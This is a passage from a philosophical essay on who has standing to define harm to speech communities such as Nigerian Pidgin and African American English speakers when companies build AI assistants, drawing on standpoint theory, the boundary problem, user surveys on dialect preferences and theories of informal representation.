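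Miranda Fricker, in *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), described two ways people can be wronged as knowers. In testimonial injustice, prejudice leads a listener to believe a speaker less than she deserves, as when a support agent takes a complaint less seriously because it is in Pidgin. In hermeneutical injustice, people struggle to understand or explain their own experience because their society has no concept for it. Fricker's best-known example is sexual harassment, which women endured long before it had a name. A complaint form might do something similar on a small scale if it has categories for "inaccurate" and "offensive" but none for a machine that always answers Pidgin in English.

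These arguments give people with the relevant experience standing to testify and, where they have thought about that experience with others, to interpret it. They don't obviously give anyone the power to decide. *Standpoints, Knowledge, and Power* argues that they can, and proposes a "standpoint epistocracy", or rule by those who know, based on knowledge of disadvantage and oppression rather than facts from books. The political philosopher David Estlund objected to earlier proposals for rule by the knowledgeable on the grounds that being right doesn't give someone authority over others, and his objection applies here too. A doctor usually understands an operation better than her patient but still needs the patient's consent.

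### Past wrongs

Colonial powers imposed English on people in Ghana, Nigeria, Kenya and South Africa, and it later became the language of the documents that developers collect training data from. *Decolonizing Linguistic Policies in Automated Speech Recognition* (Cunningham, Mensah and colleagues, 2026) therefore objects to the term "low-resource language", which makes the shortage of text look natural.

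People who have been wronged can demand an answer and usually some repair, even if the present harm is slight. Past wrongs can also justify a veto over conduct that would repeat them. If officials once recorded people to watch them, those people have good reason to refuse a system that listens all day, however accurate it is. Cunningham and colleagues use the term "productive non-recognition" for cases in which a community prefers that a system not recognise or record certain speech, for reasons of privacy or cultural protocol.

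But a history of injustice doesn't give anyone special insight into what *mumu* means now, and the company may not have committed the injustice. A firm founded in 2020 did not ban a language from schools, though it may profit from bans that others imposed. Philosophers disagree about how much those who benefit from a wrong owe its victims.

### Does a community's judgement make something a harm?

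In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates asks whether the gods love what is pious because it is pious, or whether it is pious because they love it. We can ask the same about a community and harm. If Pidgin speakers judge that an answer harms them, their judgement might be what makes the answer harmful, or it might be evidence, possibly very good evidence, of a harm that would exist whatever they thought.

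One view is that something harms a speech community because its speakers judge that it does. If the speakers are divided, there is then either no fact about whether the community has been harmed, or a separate fact for each faction. The developer can adopt a rule, such as going with the majority, but opinions about harm cannot settle which rule to adopt. Misinformed speakers pose a worse problem, because this view implies that the community cannot be mistaken about harm. If a false rumour persuades everyone that a safe medicine is poison, an assistant that recommends the medicine harms them by definition. Defenders can appeal to what speakers would judge if they knew the facts, but then the developer needs evidence about a judgement that nobody has made.

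If the judgement is only evidence, a division is easier to handle. The eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet showed that when $n$ people (an odd number) vote independently on a question with a right answer, and each has the same probability $p$ of being right, the majority is right with probability

$$P = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^{k} (1-p)^{n-k}$$

Each term is the probability that exactly $k$ people are right, and the sum covers every $k$ that makes a majority. With 101 voters who are each right 60 percent of the time, the majority is right about 98 percent of the time. If each is right only 40 percent of the time, the majority is right about 2 percent of the time.

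Liam Kofi Bright builds on results of this kind in *Duboisian leadership through standpoint epistemology* (2024). Bright takes a marginalised group's standpoint to be the view that would win a majority vote among its affected members, and argues that this view deserves deference under conditions common in real oppression. Under this proposal, no one has to decide who has achieved the right consciousness. Bright suspects that in practice people are counted as having achieved it when they come to agree with holders of humanities doctorates.

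Milanovich (2025), in *Distinguishing Situated Knowledge and Standpoint Theory*, replies that a dominant ideology can distort a group's own beliefs, so representing what most members think is not the same as understanding their situation. Many creole speakers, for example, learned at school that their language is a broken form of a European one, and some will tell a company that a machine should correct it. If they are wrong, their errors have a common source, which violates Condorcet's condition of independence, so the agreement of a hundred people who repeat what the same teacher taught them may be little better as evidence than the opinion of one.

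Milanovich is right that this happens, but a developer is badly placed to act on it, because a company that may discount any opinion it attributes to ideology can use that reason to dismiss whatever would cost it money. The developer would do better to give people the relevant facts, ask them again, and publish both results.

The two views also differ over changes of mind. In 1928 the sociologist W. E. B. Du Bois defended the word "Negro" against a high-school student who wanted to abolish it. Most Black Americans now reject the word, but it would be strange to say they have discovered that it was already an insult when Du Bois used it. It became an insult when the norm changed. By contrast, parents might approve of teachers beating their children for speaking a creole and later come to think it was wrong, but the beatings were harmful even while the parents approved.

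The most plausible answer is therefore mixed. A community's norms make a word an insult, much as people's acceptance makes a banknote money. But the community's judgement about whether the insult sets back anyone's interests is evidence on that question and does not settle it, just as people's acceptance of banknotes does not settle whether inflation is harmful.

### The case for leaving it to members

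Some people hold that only members may define harm to their community. The argument for this view needs roughly four premises:

1. Whether something harms a speech community depends on what it means to the members.
2. Only members can know what it means to them.
3. Only people who know what a harm consists in are entitled to define it.
4. A member whom the developer consults conveys what the members know.

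If all four are true, the developer should find a member and adopt her definition. *Epistemic Solidarity and Deference* (Blog of the American Philosophical Association, 2024) makes a sympathetic case for deferring to oppressed groups in certain contexts. It cites an advocate for autistic people, who said that anyone acting on behalf of a population has to defer to the leadership of the people directly affected. The advocate added that nobody should set policy for a community without consulting it, which is a considerably weaker requirement because a developer can consult people and then disagree with them.

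The wrong dose of medicine is a counterexample to the claim that harm depends on what something means to the members. A defender can restrict the claim to insults, mockery and similar harms, but must then account for cases where members accept a harm to a minority among them. Suppose most Pidgin speakers see nothing wrong with a joke that calls gay men diseased, but gay Pidgin speakers find it degrading and fear that it encourages violence. The joke has no single meaning for "the members", and if the majority's reading settles the matter, the people with the most to lose have no grounds for complaint.

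Such cases are plausible. Mor (2025), in *It's a Global Village (If You Speak the Right Language)*, notes that those who write online in digitally marginalised languages sometimes belong to the stronger subgroups of speakers, which silences women, LGBTQ+ people and people with disabilities who speak the same language. A model could pick up prejudice against these groups from such text, and then again from the approval of similar speakers.

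The claim that only members can know what something means to them depends on how strictly we take "can". Tilton and Toole distinguish practical deference from pure deference. Most of us give climate scientists practical deference because we lack the time to learn what they know. Pure deference is for truths we could not reach on our own however hard we tried. The argument requires pure deference, but an outsider who lives in Lagos for ten years can learn when *mumu* is affectionate. Tilton and Toole add that people who defer out of habit never develop the skills to ask good questions or look for evidence themselves. A defender can fairly reply that the company's engineers have not lived in Lagos for ten years and have a release date in March, which supports practical deference for now.

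Others may be entitled to speak even if members know best. In *The Problem of Speaking for Others*, the philosopher Alcoff (1991) asked whether it is ever valid to speak for people less privileged than oneself. She took the dangers seriously. One of her examples is Anne Cameron, a white Canadian who wrote first-person accounts of the lives of Native Canadian women until a group of Native Canadian writers asked her to move over.

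But Alcoff also thought it would be a mistake for everyone to speak only for themselves, because what we say and fail to say affects other people anyway. Her essay, available in German as *Das Problem, für andere zu sprechen*, describes a theorist who was expected to lecture on the politics of postmodernism. He said that as a white man he did not feel able to speak for the feminist and postcolonial perspectives involved, and lectured on architecture instead. A developer that declines to take any view on insults in Pidgin is in much the same position, except that its model still responds to Pidgin speakers. Alcoff wants people who speak for others to examine why they want to, consider how their own position shapes what they say, remain answerable for it, and look at its effects, all of which an outsider can do.

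The weakest premise is that a consulted member conveys what the members know. In *Being-in-the-Room Privilege*, the philosopher Táíwò recalls a freelance journalist who offered him a story because she had no idea what it was like to be Black. He is Black, but he was also a professor, and he had not grown up in the kind of poor neighbourhood she had in mind. He thinks that if he had, they would probably not have been on the phone. Access to influential circles depends on education, money and immigration law, so the members one meets there tend to differ from the rest in exactly the respects that matter. Táíwò contrasts about 112,000 Nigerian-Americans with advanced degrees with 82 million Nigerians living on less than a dollar a day.

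Deferring to whoever is present therefore encourages what Táíwò calls elite capture, in which a group's most advantaged members control its agenda and resources. A San Francisco developer that asks its Nigerian engineers about *mumu* runs this risk. The engineers may not want to be spokespeople. Townsend and Lupin point out that people sometimes treat someone as a group's spokesperson when neither that person nor the group sees them that way. Wendy Salkin, a philosopher of informal representation, gives the example of the only Black person in a room, whom others treat as speaking for all Black people.

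Táíwò concedes that deference is often an improvement on earlier practice, and that the person deferred to may well know more than anyone else present. He objects to treating the group of people in the room as fixed. His example of an alternative is the campaign over lead in the water of Flint, Michigan. The state's environmental agency insisted that the water was safe, but residents had noticed its colour and smell. They recruited scientists, distributed sample kits to their neighbours and proved the agency wrong. The residents did not need to show that outsiders could not understand them, and the scientists' tests did not replace what the residents knew.

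The argument still supports a presumption that a developer should start from the judgement of a reasonably wide range of members about what words and gestures mean, and depart from it only for a good reason. The joke about gay men provides one, because gay Pidgin speakers are members too. The philosopher Leslie Green called such people internal minorities, and every ground that supports the community's claim on the company also supports their claim within the community: the joke affects them most, they share the language, they know what it is like to hear it, and many have suffered for who they are. Some will object that an outside company repeats a colonial habit when it overrules the majority. Given the history, that worry deserves weight, but it does not remove the minority's claim.

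A more troubling reply is that a company can nearly always find some member of the community who agrees with it. To side with a minority honestly, the company should be able to cite an interest that doesn't depend on anyone's norms, such as safety from attack, and testimony from more than one or two of the people concerned.

### How writers on language technology use these grounds

Mor bases standing mainly on being affected. She applies the political philosopher Nancy Fraser's definition of justice as parity of participation, meaning social arrangements that let everyone take part in social life as peers. Fraser identifies three kinds of obstacle to this parity, and Mor finds all of them in language technology. People may lack resources, as when English supplied about 93 percent of the text for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. Institutions may treat their culture as worth less. People may also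 have no part in decisions, including the prior decision about whose claims count. Mor's example of this last obstacle is the 2023 US executive order on AI, since rescinded, which addressed discrimination in housing and criminal justice but not between languages. Most of the people whom American models serve badly in their own languages cannot vote in the United States, just as Dahl's Latin American friend could not.

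Fraser's principle of participatory parity gives a speech community more than standing to complain, because people who may only object to others' decisions are not their peers. The principle also limits how the community may use its standing, since Fraser wants recognition for individual members' status as full partners, not for a group's identity as such. A majority within the community that defined harm so as to exclude its women or gay members would violate parity, just as a developer that excluded the community would.

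Mor credits Fraser with the all-affected principle, but Fraser later preferred a version of the all-subjected principle, which gives people a claim when a common structure of governance sets the ground rules of their interaction. That principle applies fairly well to a widely used model. It would more clearly cover people who have to use the assistant to reach their bank than people whom the model only describes to others.

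*Why AI Is WEIRD and Shouldn't Be This Way* (Mihalcea, Ignat and colleagues, 2025) bases standing to define a harm mainly on knowledge from experience. It gives the example of Petru, an imagined eleven-year-old Romanian who asks an AI system for male role models and gets the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu. The paper attributes such answers to an outsider's view of the country and calls for more diverse annotators and developers. It cites a 2018 report that 75 percent of workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a popular labelling platform, were in the United States.

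More Romanian annotators would help with many things, but perhaps not with Petru's question. Polls in Romania have repeatedly found that many people remember Ceaușescu as a good leader, so a vote among Romanians might not go the way Mihalcea and colleagues expect. Hiring a more diverse staff brings in people who can testify and interpret, but the hiring process selects them in the way Táíwò describes.

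Cunningham and colleagues draw on all four grounds and ask for the strongest forms of standing. Communities would define what counts as accurate and appropriate behaviour before developers turn it into labels and metrics, help decide whether a system goes into service, and keep the right to withdraw their recordings. The people most affected would have the greatest say in evaluation. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate why interpretation matters with the Twi phrase *wo maame awo wo*, which can express admiration but may look like an insult when translated literally.

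Cunningham and colleagues' procedure for auditing a speech system separates expertise from standing quite well. A technical evaluator computes the error rates, a local specialist joins when the stakes are high, and fluent members of the community judge whether an error is serious. When those members disagree, they settle the matter among themselves and record their reasons, so that outsiders cannot outvote them. Cunningham and colleagues warn that participation without safeguards can lead to "representational capture", but they require only that the community evaluators on their minimum panel be fluent. Someone like Táíwò could presumably meet that requirement without being representative of the community.

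## Who counts as a member, and what members disagree about

Suppose the company in Lagos decides to ask Pidgin speakers about *mumu* and advertises for volunteers. The woman who left Lagos for Houston twenty years ago replies, and so does her daughter, who understands every insult her mother uses but cannot form a sentence in Pidgin. The company could let Pidgin speakers vote on whether the daughter is one of them, but it would first have to decide whether she can vote.

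### Voting on who may vote

A group cannot vote on who belongs to it until someone has decided who may vote, and an earlier vote to decide that would face the same problem. Political theorists call this the boundary problem.

Suppose 60 people speak Pidgin, another 50 only understand it, and they disagree about whether the listeners are members. Of the speakers, 35 want to keep the listeners out and 25 want them in. All 50 listeners want to be in. The listeners are excluded by 35 to 25 if only speakers vote, but admitted by 75 to 35 if everybody votes. In both cases, the people who voted are the same people the result counts as members, so both sides can claim to have won fairly.

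Arrhenius, in *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory*, gives Northern Ireland as a real case. An old-style Unionist thinks a referendum should cover the whole United Kingdom, while an Irish nationalist regards that border as arbitrary and such a referendum as a kind of gerrymandering. Both may be sincere democrats. Arrhenius quotes the political theorist Frederick Whelan, who concluded that democratic theory cannot settle such disputes.

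Valentini's *Who Should Decide?* lists an affinity principle alongside the all-affected and all-subjected principles. It gives a say to people who share national, social or cultural ties. This principle has fewer defenders than the other two, but it comes closest to how most people think of a speech community. It does not specify how much a person must share to qualify.

A developer has an advantage over a state in deciding who counts as a member, because it can ask different people about different things, while a state needs a single electoral roll for most purposes.

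### Four tests of membership

Fluency is the obvious test of membership. *DialectGen* (2025), a benchmark for English dialects, matched annotators to dialects with a quiz that showed them ten short excerpts and asked whether they could say each one in their own variety. The quiz requires people to judge sentences but not to produce them, so the daughter from Houston might pass a Pidgin version although she would fail an interview. A grammarian might also pass without knowing when the word *mumu* hurts.

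Any fluency test also depends on whose speech it uses as the model. According to *Toward Responsible ASR for African American English Speakers* (2025), a review of research on speech recognition, early studies of AAE concentrated on urban, working-class Black men, and later ones found that AAE varies a good deal by gender, place and age. Fluent speakers also disagree about authenticity. *Indirect Question Answering in English, German and Bavarian* (2026) asked 76 Bavarian speakers whether they would use certain AI-written answers in daily life. People from Upper Bavaria, the author's own region, rated the answers higher than people from Lower Bavaria did.

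Descent is easy to ask about and is a reasonable first filter for AAE. *Finding A Voice* (Finch, Paek and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that 80 percent of African Americans speak AAE. But Dorn and colleagues point out that some people who use AAE are not Black, and a test of descent would exclude them. The test hardly works for Nigerian Pidgin, because people of many ethnic groups use it and it doesn't belong to any one of them.

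Self-identification lets people answer for themselves, but their answers depend on what the question calls the variety. A man in Port Harcourt may speak Pidgin all day and insist that he speaks Naija, or that Pidgin is only broken English. If the company advertises for "Pidgin speakers", he may not reply. AAE has the same problem. Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues (2025) let the Black Americans they surveyed for *My LLM might Mimic AAE* choose the name, and the choices included African American English, African American Vernacular English and Ebonics. A recruiter can partly avoid the problem by showing people some sentences and asking whether they talk like that.

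The last test is whether a person is exposed to what the model does. It includes people who speak no Pidgin, such as a tenant whose Ghanaian English a screening tool mistakes for Pidgin.

The table applies the four tests to the daughter, her son, the man in Port Harcourt, and a Lebanese trader who has sold cloth in Lagos for thirty years and jokes with his customers in Pidgin.

| Person | Fluency | Descent | Self-identification | Exposure |
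|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daughter, who understands Pidgin but cannot speak it | Only if listening counts | Yes | If she chooses | If she uses the assistant |
| Lebanese trader | Yes | No | If he chooses, though others may object | Yes |
| Daughter's son, born in Houston, who knows a dozen words | No | Yes | Quite possibly | Slight |
| Man in Port Harcourt who rejects the name | Yes | Yes | Not under that name | Yes |

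No single test gives a sensible answer for all four people, but the question gets easier if we ask what each of them wants to do. The trader banks through the assistant, so he may complain about it and testify to how it treats him. He can also interpret *mumu* rather well. The daughter can interpret it too, but she learned it from a mother who left Lagos twenty years ago, and the meanings of insults change. Her son can offer little interpretation. He might still care whether a company imitates his grandmother's speech, but he has a weaker claim to decide the matter than people who deal with the assistant every day.

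The man in Port Harcourt has as good a claim to membership as anybody. If the company leaves him out because he calls Pidgin broken English, it will overestimate how proud Pidgin speakers are of the language.

Someone at the company still has to choose the membership tests, and could choose those that give the most convenient answer. The company can partly guard against this by recording how people qualify under each test and publishing the results for each test separately. If speakers, listeners and the trader all say that a bank's computer should never call anyone *mumu*, the company can act without settling who is a member.

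### Whether a model should use AAE

People who would pass every test of membership also want different things from a model. Sandoval and colleagues asked 104 Black Americans how a model should write in several settings, including a work assistant, a customer-service chat and a program that completes text messages. Participants could choose always standard English, always African American English, a switch they controlled, automatic matching of their own usage, or no preference. Standard English and the switch were the most popular answers. Support for standard English was stronger in formal settings such as email, and people were more open to automatic matching in text messages.

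The researchers also had 228 Black Americans rate passages without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. Each passage began with text from an interview or a tweet and continued with either the original words or a model's version. On a scale from −2 to 2 for containing features of AAE, the original interview continuations scored 0.18, while those by OpenAI's GPT-4o mini scored 1.18. Raters generally did not find the models' passages mocking, although they leaned slightly toward that view of the tweets that Meta's Llama 3 continued. Sandoval and colleagues conclude that models can write credible AAE, but acknowledge that a model that scores so far above real speakers may be overdoing it.

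*Not Like Us, Hunty* (Basoah, Reinecke and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 498 Black Americans who said they often used AAE tried two assistants. They watched short videos and then answered difficult questions about them, such as what colour a woman's watch was. One assistant offered help in standard English, with openings like "I'd be happy to help you with that, I believe it's". The other used AAE, as in "Fa sho, I feel like it's". Both stopped before giving the answer, so participants had to decide whether to rely on each assistant from its wording alone.

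The main analysis covered the 399 people who recognised one assistant's language as African American English (AAE). About 70 percent of them preferred the standard-English assistant. They also trusted it slightly more and accepted 72 percent of its suggestions, compared with 68 percent of the AAE assistant's.

A parallel experiment with 487 speakers of Queer slang, the slang of LGBTQ+ communities, had a different result. The 406 people in its main analysis split almost evenly between the standard-English assistant and one that said things like "Yasss queen!" They trusted the two about equally. The slang assistant frustrated them more but made them feel more strongly that someone was there. Basoah and colleagues suggest that the groups differ because many people learn AAE from their families as a first language and pick up Queer slang later in life. This explanation is plausible, but they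 did not test it.

### Why the two AAE studies need not conflict

In the survey, one group of Black Americans wanted the option of African American English (AAE), while in the experiment another group mostly preferred the standard-English assistant. These results can be consistent, because the experiment didn't let people switch between the two. Someone who wants AAE when texting a cousin and standard English when looking up a fact would have chosen the switch in the survey and the standard-English assistant in the experiment. A switch would also suit the 30 percent who preferred the AAE assistant.

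The AAE also differed. In the survey study, models continued real speech and had real examples to imitate. In the experiment, GPT-4 translated stock phrases, and participants heard only these openings from the assistant. The raters also judged mainly whether a Black American would say something, and they could think so without wanting a machine to say it.

Finch and colleagues found signs that the form of the imitation matters. They had 12 AAE-speaking students rate written chatbots, and the standard-English one scored best on every measure. The chatbots instructed to use the most AAE did worst, probably because they relied on respelled pronunciations. Raters noted that most models sounded like a young man, although the intended character was a middle-aged woman. Eight students rated spoken chatbots, and an African American voice using standard grammar did modestly better than a standard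 American voice. The samples were very small and came from one university, but the results suggest that some people who dislike written imitation like a familiar accent.

Speakers of less stigmatised varieties also expect an assistant to talk differently from its users. *DialectLLM* (2026) asked native speakers of six varieties of English, including Australian, Irish and Nigerian, to compare replies written in a user's style with replies written in an assistant's style. They preferred the assistant's style about 81 percent of the time and the user's about 4 percent. Some said that dialect features that sounded natural from a user were wrong for an assistant.

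*Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) raises the worry that models build on the work of African American artists without credit or payment. People who object on those grounds would consider a more convincing AAE assistant worse, so better imitation would not satisfy everyone.

### Understanding a variety, speaking it and correcting it

A person can want a machine to understand her without wanting it to talk like her. Basoah, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) interviewed 13 Black Americans for *Should AI Mimic People?*. Many valued writing tools for making their writing look more professional, but disliked it when the tools corrected familiar expressions or imitated AAE.

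The same distinction appears in a larger survey of speakers of German dialects and Low German, a regional language of northern Germany and the Netherlands. *What Do Dialect Speakers Want?* (Blaschke, Purschke and colleagues, 2024) reports which tools 327 speakers said they would find useful. Seventy-one percent liked the idea of an assistant that understood spoken dialect, but only 48 percent wanted one that replied in dialect. For written chatbots, the figures were 52 and 34 percent. Some respondents worried that a machine would get their own dialect wrong.

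Spell-checkers for dialect were even less popular, with 59 percent opposed and 25 percent in favor. Several people said they spell words the way they are pronounced locally, and did not want a program to change their spellings to someone else's standard.

Creole speakers disagree about spell-checkers as well. *What a Creole Wants, What a Creole Needs* (Lent, Ogueji and colleagues, 2022) reports an early survey of 37 creole speakers, recruited through Twitter and Reddit, and separate consultations with experts, including linguists and people working in language schools. Speakers of Haitian Creole, which has an academy and a movement to standardise its writing, mostly welcomed spell-checkers. Speakers of Nigerian Pidgin, many of whom value the freedom to vary their usage, resisted them as a constraint.

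In the German survey, too, Low German speakers were more favourable to spell-checkers than other respondents in Germany and Austria, while Swiss speakers were less favourable. Writers have proposed several spelling systems for Low German, whereas the Swiss speak dialect with pride but mostly write standard German. A developer therefore cannot infer from people's attachment to a variety whether they want it standardised. For example, a company that added a Pidgin spell-checker as a courtesy to its users in Lagos might annoy the people who write the most Pidgin.

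Some people want no separate technology for their language. Lent and colleagues report that speakers of Hawaiian Pidgin, nearly all of whom are fluent in English, had trouble thinking of a use for it, but wanted navigation software to understand their accents and pronounce local street names.

### What surveys of volunteers establish

Both AAE studies recruited through Prolific, a paid research website. In the experiment, more than seven in ten participants had or were studying for at least a bachelor's degree, and nearly eight in ten used a language model every week. The language screening was also easy to pass. Of 1,007 people across the two experiments, 985 passed by reporting that they understood and often used AAE or Queer slang. Participants were paid $3.75, and the consent form named the varieties the researchers were looking for. Most people probably answered the screening honestly,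 but nobody tested whether they knew the variety they reported using.

The 399 AAE speakers were not a random sample, so the 70 percent who preferred standard English could be off by more than the roughly 5-point margin of error for a random sample of that size. Suppose, hypothetically, that 75 percent of weekly AI users prefer the standard-English assistant, but only half of other AAE speakers do. A sample with 80 percent weekly users would show 70 percent support. If only 40 percent of all AAE speakers use AI weekly, the true figure is 60 percent. Recruiting ten thousand more people through the same website would not correct this, and nobody has a list of AAE speakers from which to draw a random sample.

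The problem is worse for creoles. Lent and colleagues found the greatest need for creole technology where few people speak the prestige language, as in Haiti. But 35 of their 37 respondents answered in English and the other two in French, so the survey could not reach the Haitians who need the technology most. Their result on spell-checkers for Nigerian Pidgin may rest on a handful of people. It is too weak to support the claim that Pidgin speakers oppose spell-checkers, but it is a good reason to ask more speakers before building one.

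Surveys of volunteers are better at refuting generalisations, and these are enough to show that AAE speakers neither all want replies in AAE nor all reject them. The experiment also provides decent evidence that wording affected trust among its participants, since the same people saw both assistants and the researchers balanced the order. A skewed sample doesn't necessarily distort a ranking of preferences, either. About a third of the German respondents were working to preserve their dialect, for instance as teachers or members of heritage societies, and these activists were generally keener on dialect technology. When Blaschke and colleagues excluded them, the ranking of the tools barely changed.

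### Does a preference for standard English reflect stigma?

One participant in the experiment wrote that the AAE assistant sounded as if it didn't know how to speak "proper English". Schools have taught generations of Black Americans to hear AAE that way. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster described how people adapt their wants to what they can get. An AAE speaker who has never encountered technology that used AAE well may have done the same. Finch and colleagues suggest that people expect standard English from technology because it has always dominated there, and that their preferences could change with exposure.

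The comments give the stigma explanation only limited support. Basoah and colleagues classified just 8 of the 498 participants' comments as calling AAE improper. Far more people said that the standard-English assistant was easy to understand (78) or that they liked its formality (58). But a preference for formality may come from the same schooling, and people do not always know or admit why they prefer something.

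Several other reasons would lead to the same choice, and a count of preferences would not distinguish between them. A woman may think highly of AAE but want standard English from a writing tool because her employer would penalise anything else. Her preference is then a sensible response to other people's prejudice. Another may think the tool imitates AAE badly. A third may think that AAE belongs to Black people and that a company's machine should not use it, which is closer to pride than to shame. One participant disliked the idea of an AI using AAE, especially if someone who wasn't Black had programmed it.

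In the German survey, 70 percent of respondents valued the diversity of their dialect, yet fewer than half wanted an assistant to reply in it, so people can be fond of a variety without wanting to hear it from a machine. But the activists were more favourable to written replies in dialect than the other respondents, as we would expect if attachment to a dialect made people want more of it.

A fairer test would let AAE speakers use two equally well-made assistants for several months. Researchers could also ask those who chose standard English whether they would still choose it if no teacher or employer minded. The stigma explanation would look weak if most of them would, and stronger if many changed their minds. But people also get used to things they had good reason to dislike, so the later preference would not necessarily be truer.

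AAE speakers can tell one another that a preference for standard English comes from stigma, because the listener shares much of their experience and can answer back. Researchers may propose the same explanation as long as they look for evidence against it. But neither speakers nor researchers can simply discount the preference, because if schooling discredits a woman's preference for standard English, a linguistics degree might as easily discredit her neighbour's preference for AAE.

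Because the company has money at stake, it has the weakest claim to make this diagnosis, and it shouldn't discount opinions as products of ideology. It might also cite the 70 percent to avoid spending anything on AAE. That would be a mistake even if everyone in the experiment meant what they said, because people can prefer replies in standard English and still want the assistant to understand AAE.

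If replies have a setting that users can switch, the company does not have to judge anyone's motives, but it still has to choose a default, which many people never change. Where users cannot choose, as with a shared filter, a single rule has to cover both people who hear bad English and people who hear mockery.

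## Unelected spokespeople and when they may be relied on

The company in Lagos needs one rule about *mumu* for its shared filter, and it cannot ask every Pidgin speaker. Someone on the team writes to a linguist in Ibadan who has published on Pidgin. A colleague suggests a comedian with a huge following who uses the word in half his sketches. The company also pays twelve Pidgin speakers to compare the assistant's answers. Nobody elected any of these people, but the staff may soon quote their opinions as the views of Pidgin speakers in general.

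In *Speaking for Others*, Salkin (2024) calls an unelected spokesperson an informal political representative. An audience treats such a person as speaking or acting for others on a matter fit for broad public discussion, although nobody elected or selected them by a systematic procedure. Her examples range from Martin Luther King Jr. to a neighbour who happens to be free on the night the city council meets.

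### How an audience makes a spokesperson

In December 1955, on the fourth day of the bus boycott in Montgomery, Alabama, a delegation of Black residents met the city's leaders. The mayor asked who the spokesman was, everyone looked at Martin Luther King Jr., and the mayor told him to come forward. King later wrote that he had neither started nor suggested the protest. Salkin uses the scene in *The Conscription of Informal Political Representatives* (2021) to illustrate her main claim that people become informal representatives when and because an audience takes them to be speaking for a group.

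An audience can make someone a group's spokesperson in four ways. It can ascribe the person's words to the group, as when a manager hears the comedian say he likes being called *mumu* and writes in the minutes that Pidgin speakers like it. It can treat the person as a credible source on what the group values or wants. It can rely on the person's word when trying to understand the group. It can also invite the person to stand in for the group where the group's interests are at stake, for instance on an advisory panel. The company could treat the linguist in all four ways without thinking of her as a representative. She would then be the spokesperson for Pidgin speakers at the company, even if speakers in Port Harcourt had never heard of her.

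This definition requires neither the group's authorisation nor the spokesperson's consent. Salkin imagines Ambor, a student who grew up in Jamaica and has recently moved to the United States. When a seminar turns to growing up Black in America, her 14 white classmates all look at her, although they know where she comes from. Salkin agrees that they are making a mistake, but still counts Ambor as a representative because what she says next will shape what they believe about Black American students. The definition depends on who has that influence, and leaves open whether they ought to have it.

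Salkin calls people conscripts when others treat them as spokespeople without their knowledge or against their wishes. The writer Ta-Nehisi Coates, whom newspapers presented as the voice of Black America, said, "I didn't ask for a crown." Paid annotators are likely conscripts too. An annotator who marks one answer as better is giving her own opinion, and she may never learn that it is treated as her community's opinion in a reward model. Smith, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping the Future of Generative AI for Black Communities*, reviewed 91 computing papers and found that 14 had engaged Black communities directly. Only three of these, including Dorn and colleagues' study of angry tweets, treated community members as sources of knowledge rather than subjects. Four papers used Black annotators as experts on AAE.

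The four actions may cover too many cases. If a researcher surveys a thousand Pidgin speakers, the company will rely on her report of their preferences, but it would be odd to say that she speaks for them. Salkin's 2021 article handles this case better than her book does, because in the article the four actions are only signs of representation, which become more convincing as they accumulate. Anyone can check the researcher's report against her data, whereas the company has only the comedian's word for what his audience thinks.

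### Claims to represent, and who can reject them

Saward's *The Representative Claim* (2006) offers a different theory, which starts from the claim that somebody represents a group. Such a claim has five parts: a maker presents a subject as standing for an object, which is related to a referent, and offers the claim to an audience. Suppose the company announces that it worked with the Pidgin community and names the comedian. The company is the maker and the comedian is the subject. The referent is the millions of people who speak Pidgin, and the object is the announcement's picture of them, perhaps as easygoing people who enjoy a good insult. The audience might be customers or a regulator.

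The distinction between object and referent shows that whoever claims to represent people also portrays them. The people portrayed can "read back" the claim by asking what right its maker has to say what they want. Saward thinks every claim is open to this, but he also warns that claims can silence people by appropriating their voice. People can dispute a claim only if they have heard of it, and if the comedian's advice goes into an internal document, Pidgin speakers will see only the filter.

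Salkin replies that a claim to represent a group produces only a would-be representative until an audience believes it. In January 1956 Montgomery's mayor met three little-known Black ministers from outside the organisation that ran the bus boycott. He then told the press that they had agreed to a settlement, with ten front seats reserved for white passengers and ten rear seats for Black ones. Salkin thinks the mayor did not believe the ministers represented anyone, since he knew that King was the leading spokesman, but wanted other people to believe it. A company may first be the audience, sincerely taking the comedian's word about Pidgin speakers, and later use his name to persuade the public that it has consulted them.

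In *Who Elected Oxfam?* (2018), the political theorist Laura Montanaro argues that self-appointed representatives, such as charities that speak for the poor, can still be democratic. She distinguishes the people whose interests are affected from those who can in practice authorise the representative and hold it to account. For a charity, the second group may be mostly donors. The comedian's fans can stop watching him and the company can stop paying him, but a market trader who has never seen his sketches can do neither, even if she uses the assistant every day. Salkin objects that Montanaro and Saward mostly describe volunteers. That is a fair criticism of their theories as general accounts, but Montanaro's question about who can hold a representative to account also applies to conscripts.

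Representation can be more or less formal. Salkin (2021), in *Democracy within, justice without*, lists four features that make it more formal: a systematic way of authorising representatives, a group with a well-defined membership, a systematic way of holding representatives to account, and written rules for how they treat the people they represent. A member of parliament usually has all four. The annotators have contracts, written guidelines and a supervisor who can dismiss them. These resemble some of the four features, but they make the annotators answerable to the company and give Pidgin speakers no control over them.

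### Testing the linguist, the comedian and the annotators

Salkin's test for audiences is strict. According to Salkin, in *Speaking for Others*, an audience may treat someone as speaking for a group only after concluding that four conditions hold:

1. It is reasonable to believe that the person knows enough to speak for the group in this context.
2. The person is willing.
3. The group has authorised the person, or would do so.
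4. There is no presumption against treating the person as a spokesperson, or the audience has rebutted it.

Such a presumption often arises when members of a dominant group turn to a member of a subordinated group, because they tend to assume that everyone in that group thinks alike. Salkin imagines that Ambor has become president of the Black Student Association, or writes a well-researched newspaper column about Black students at her university. Either role would give her classmates reason to think she is knowledgeable and some reason to think she is willing. But the association's members may be a minority of Black students, and nobody elects a columnist, although praise from other Black students would be some evidence of support. Salkin thinks the presumption remains very strong even then.

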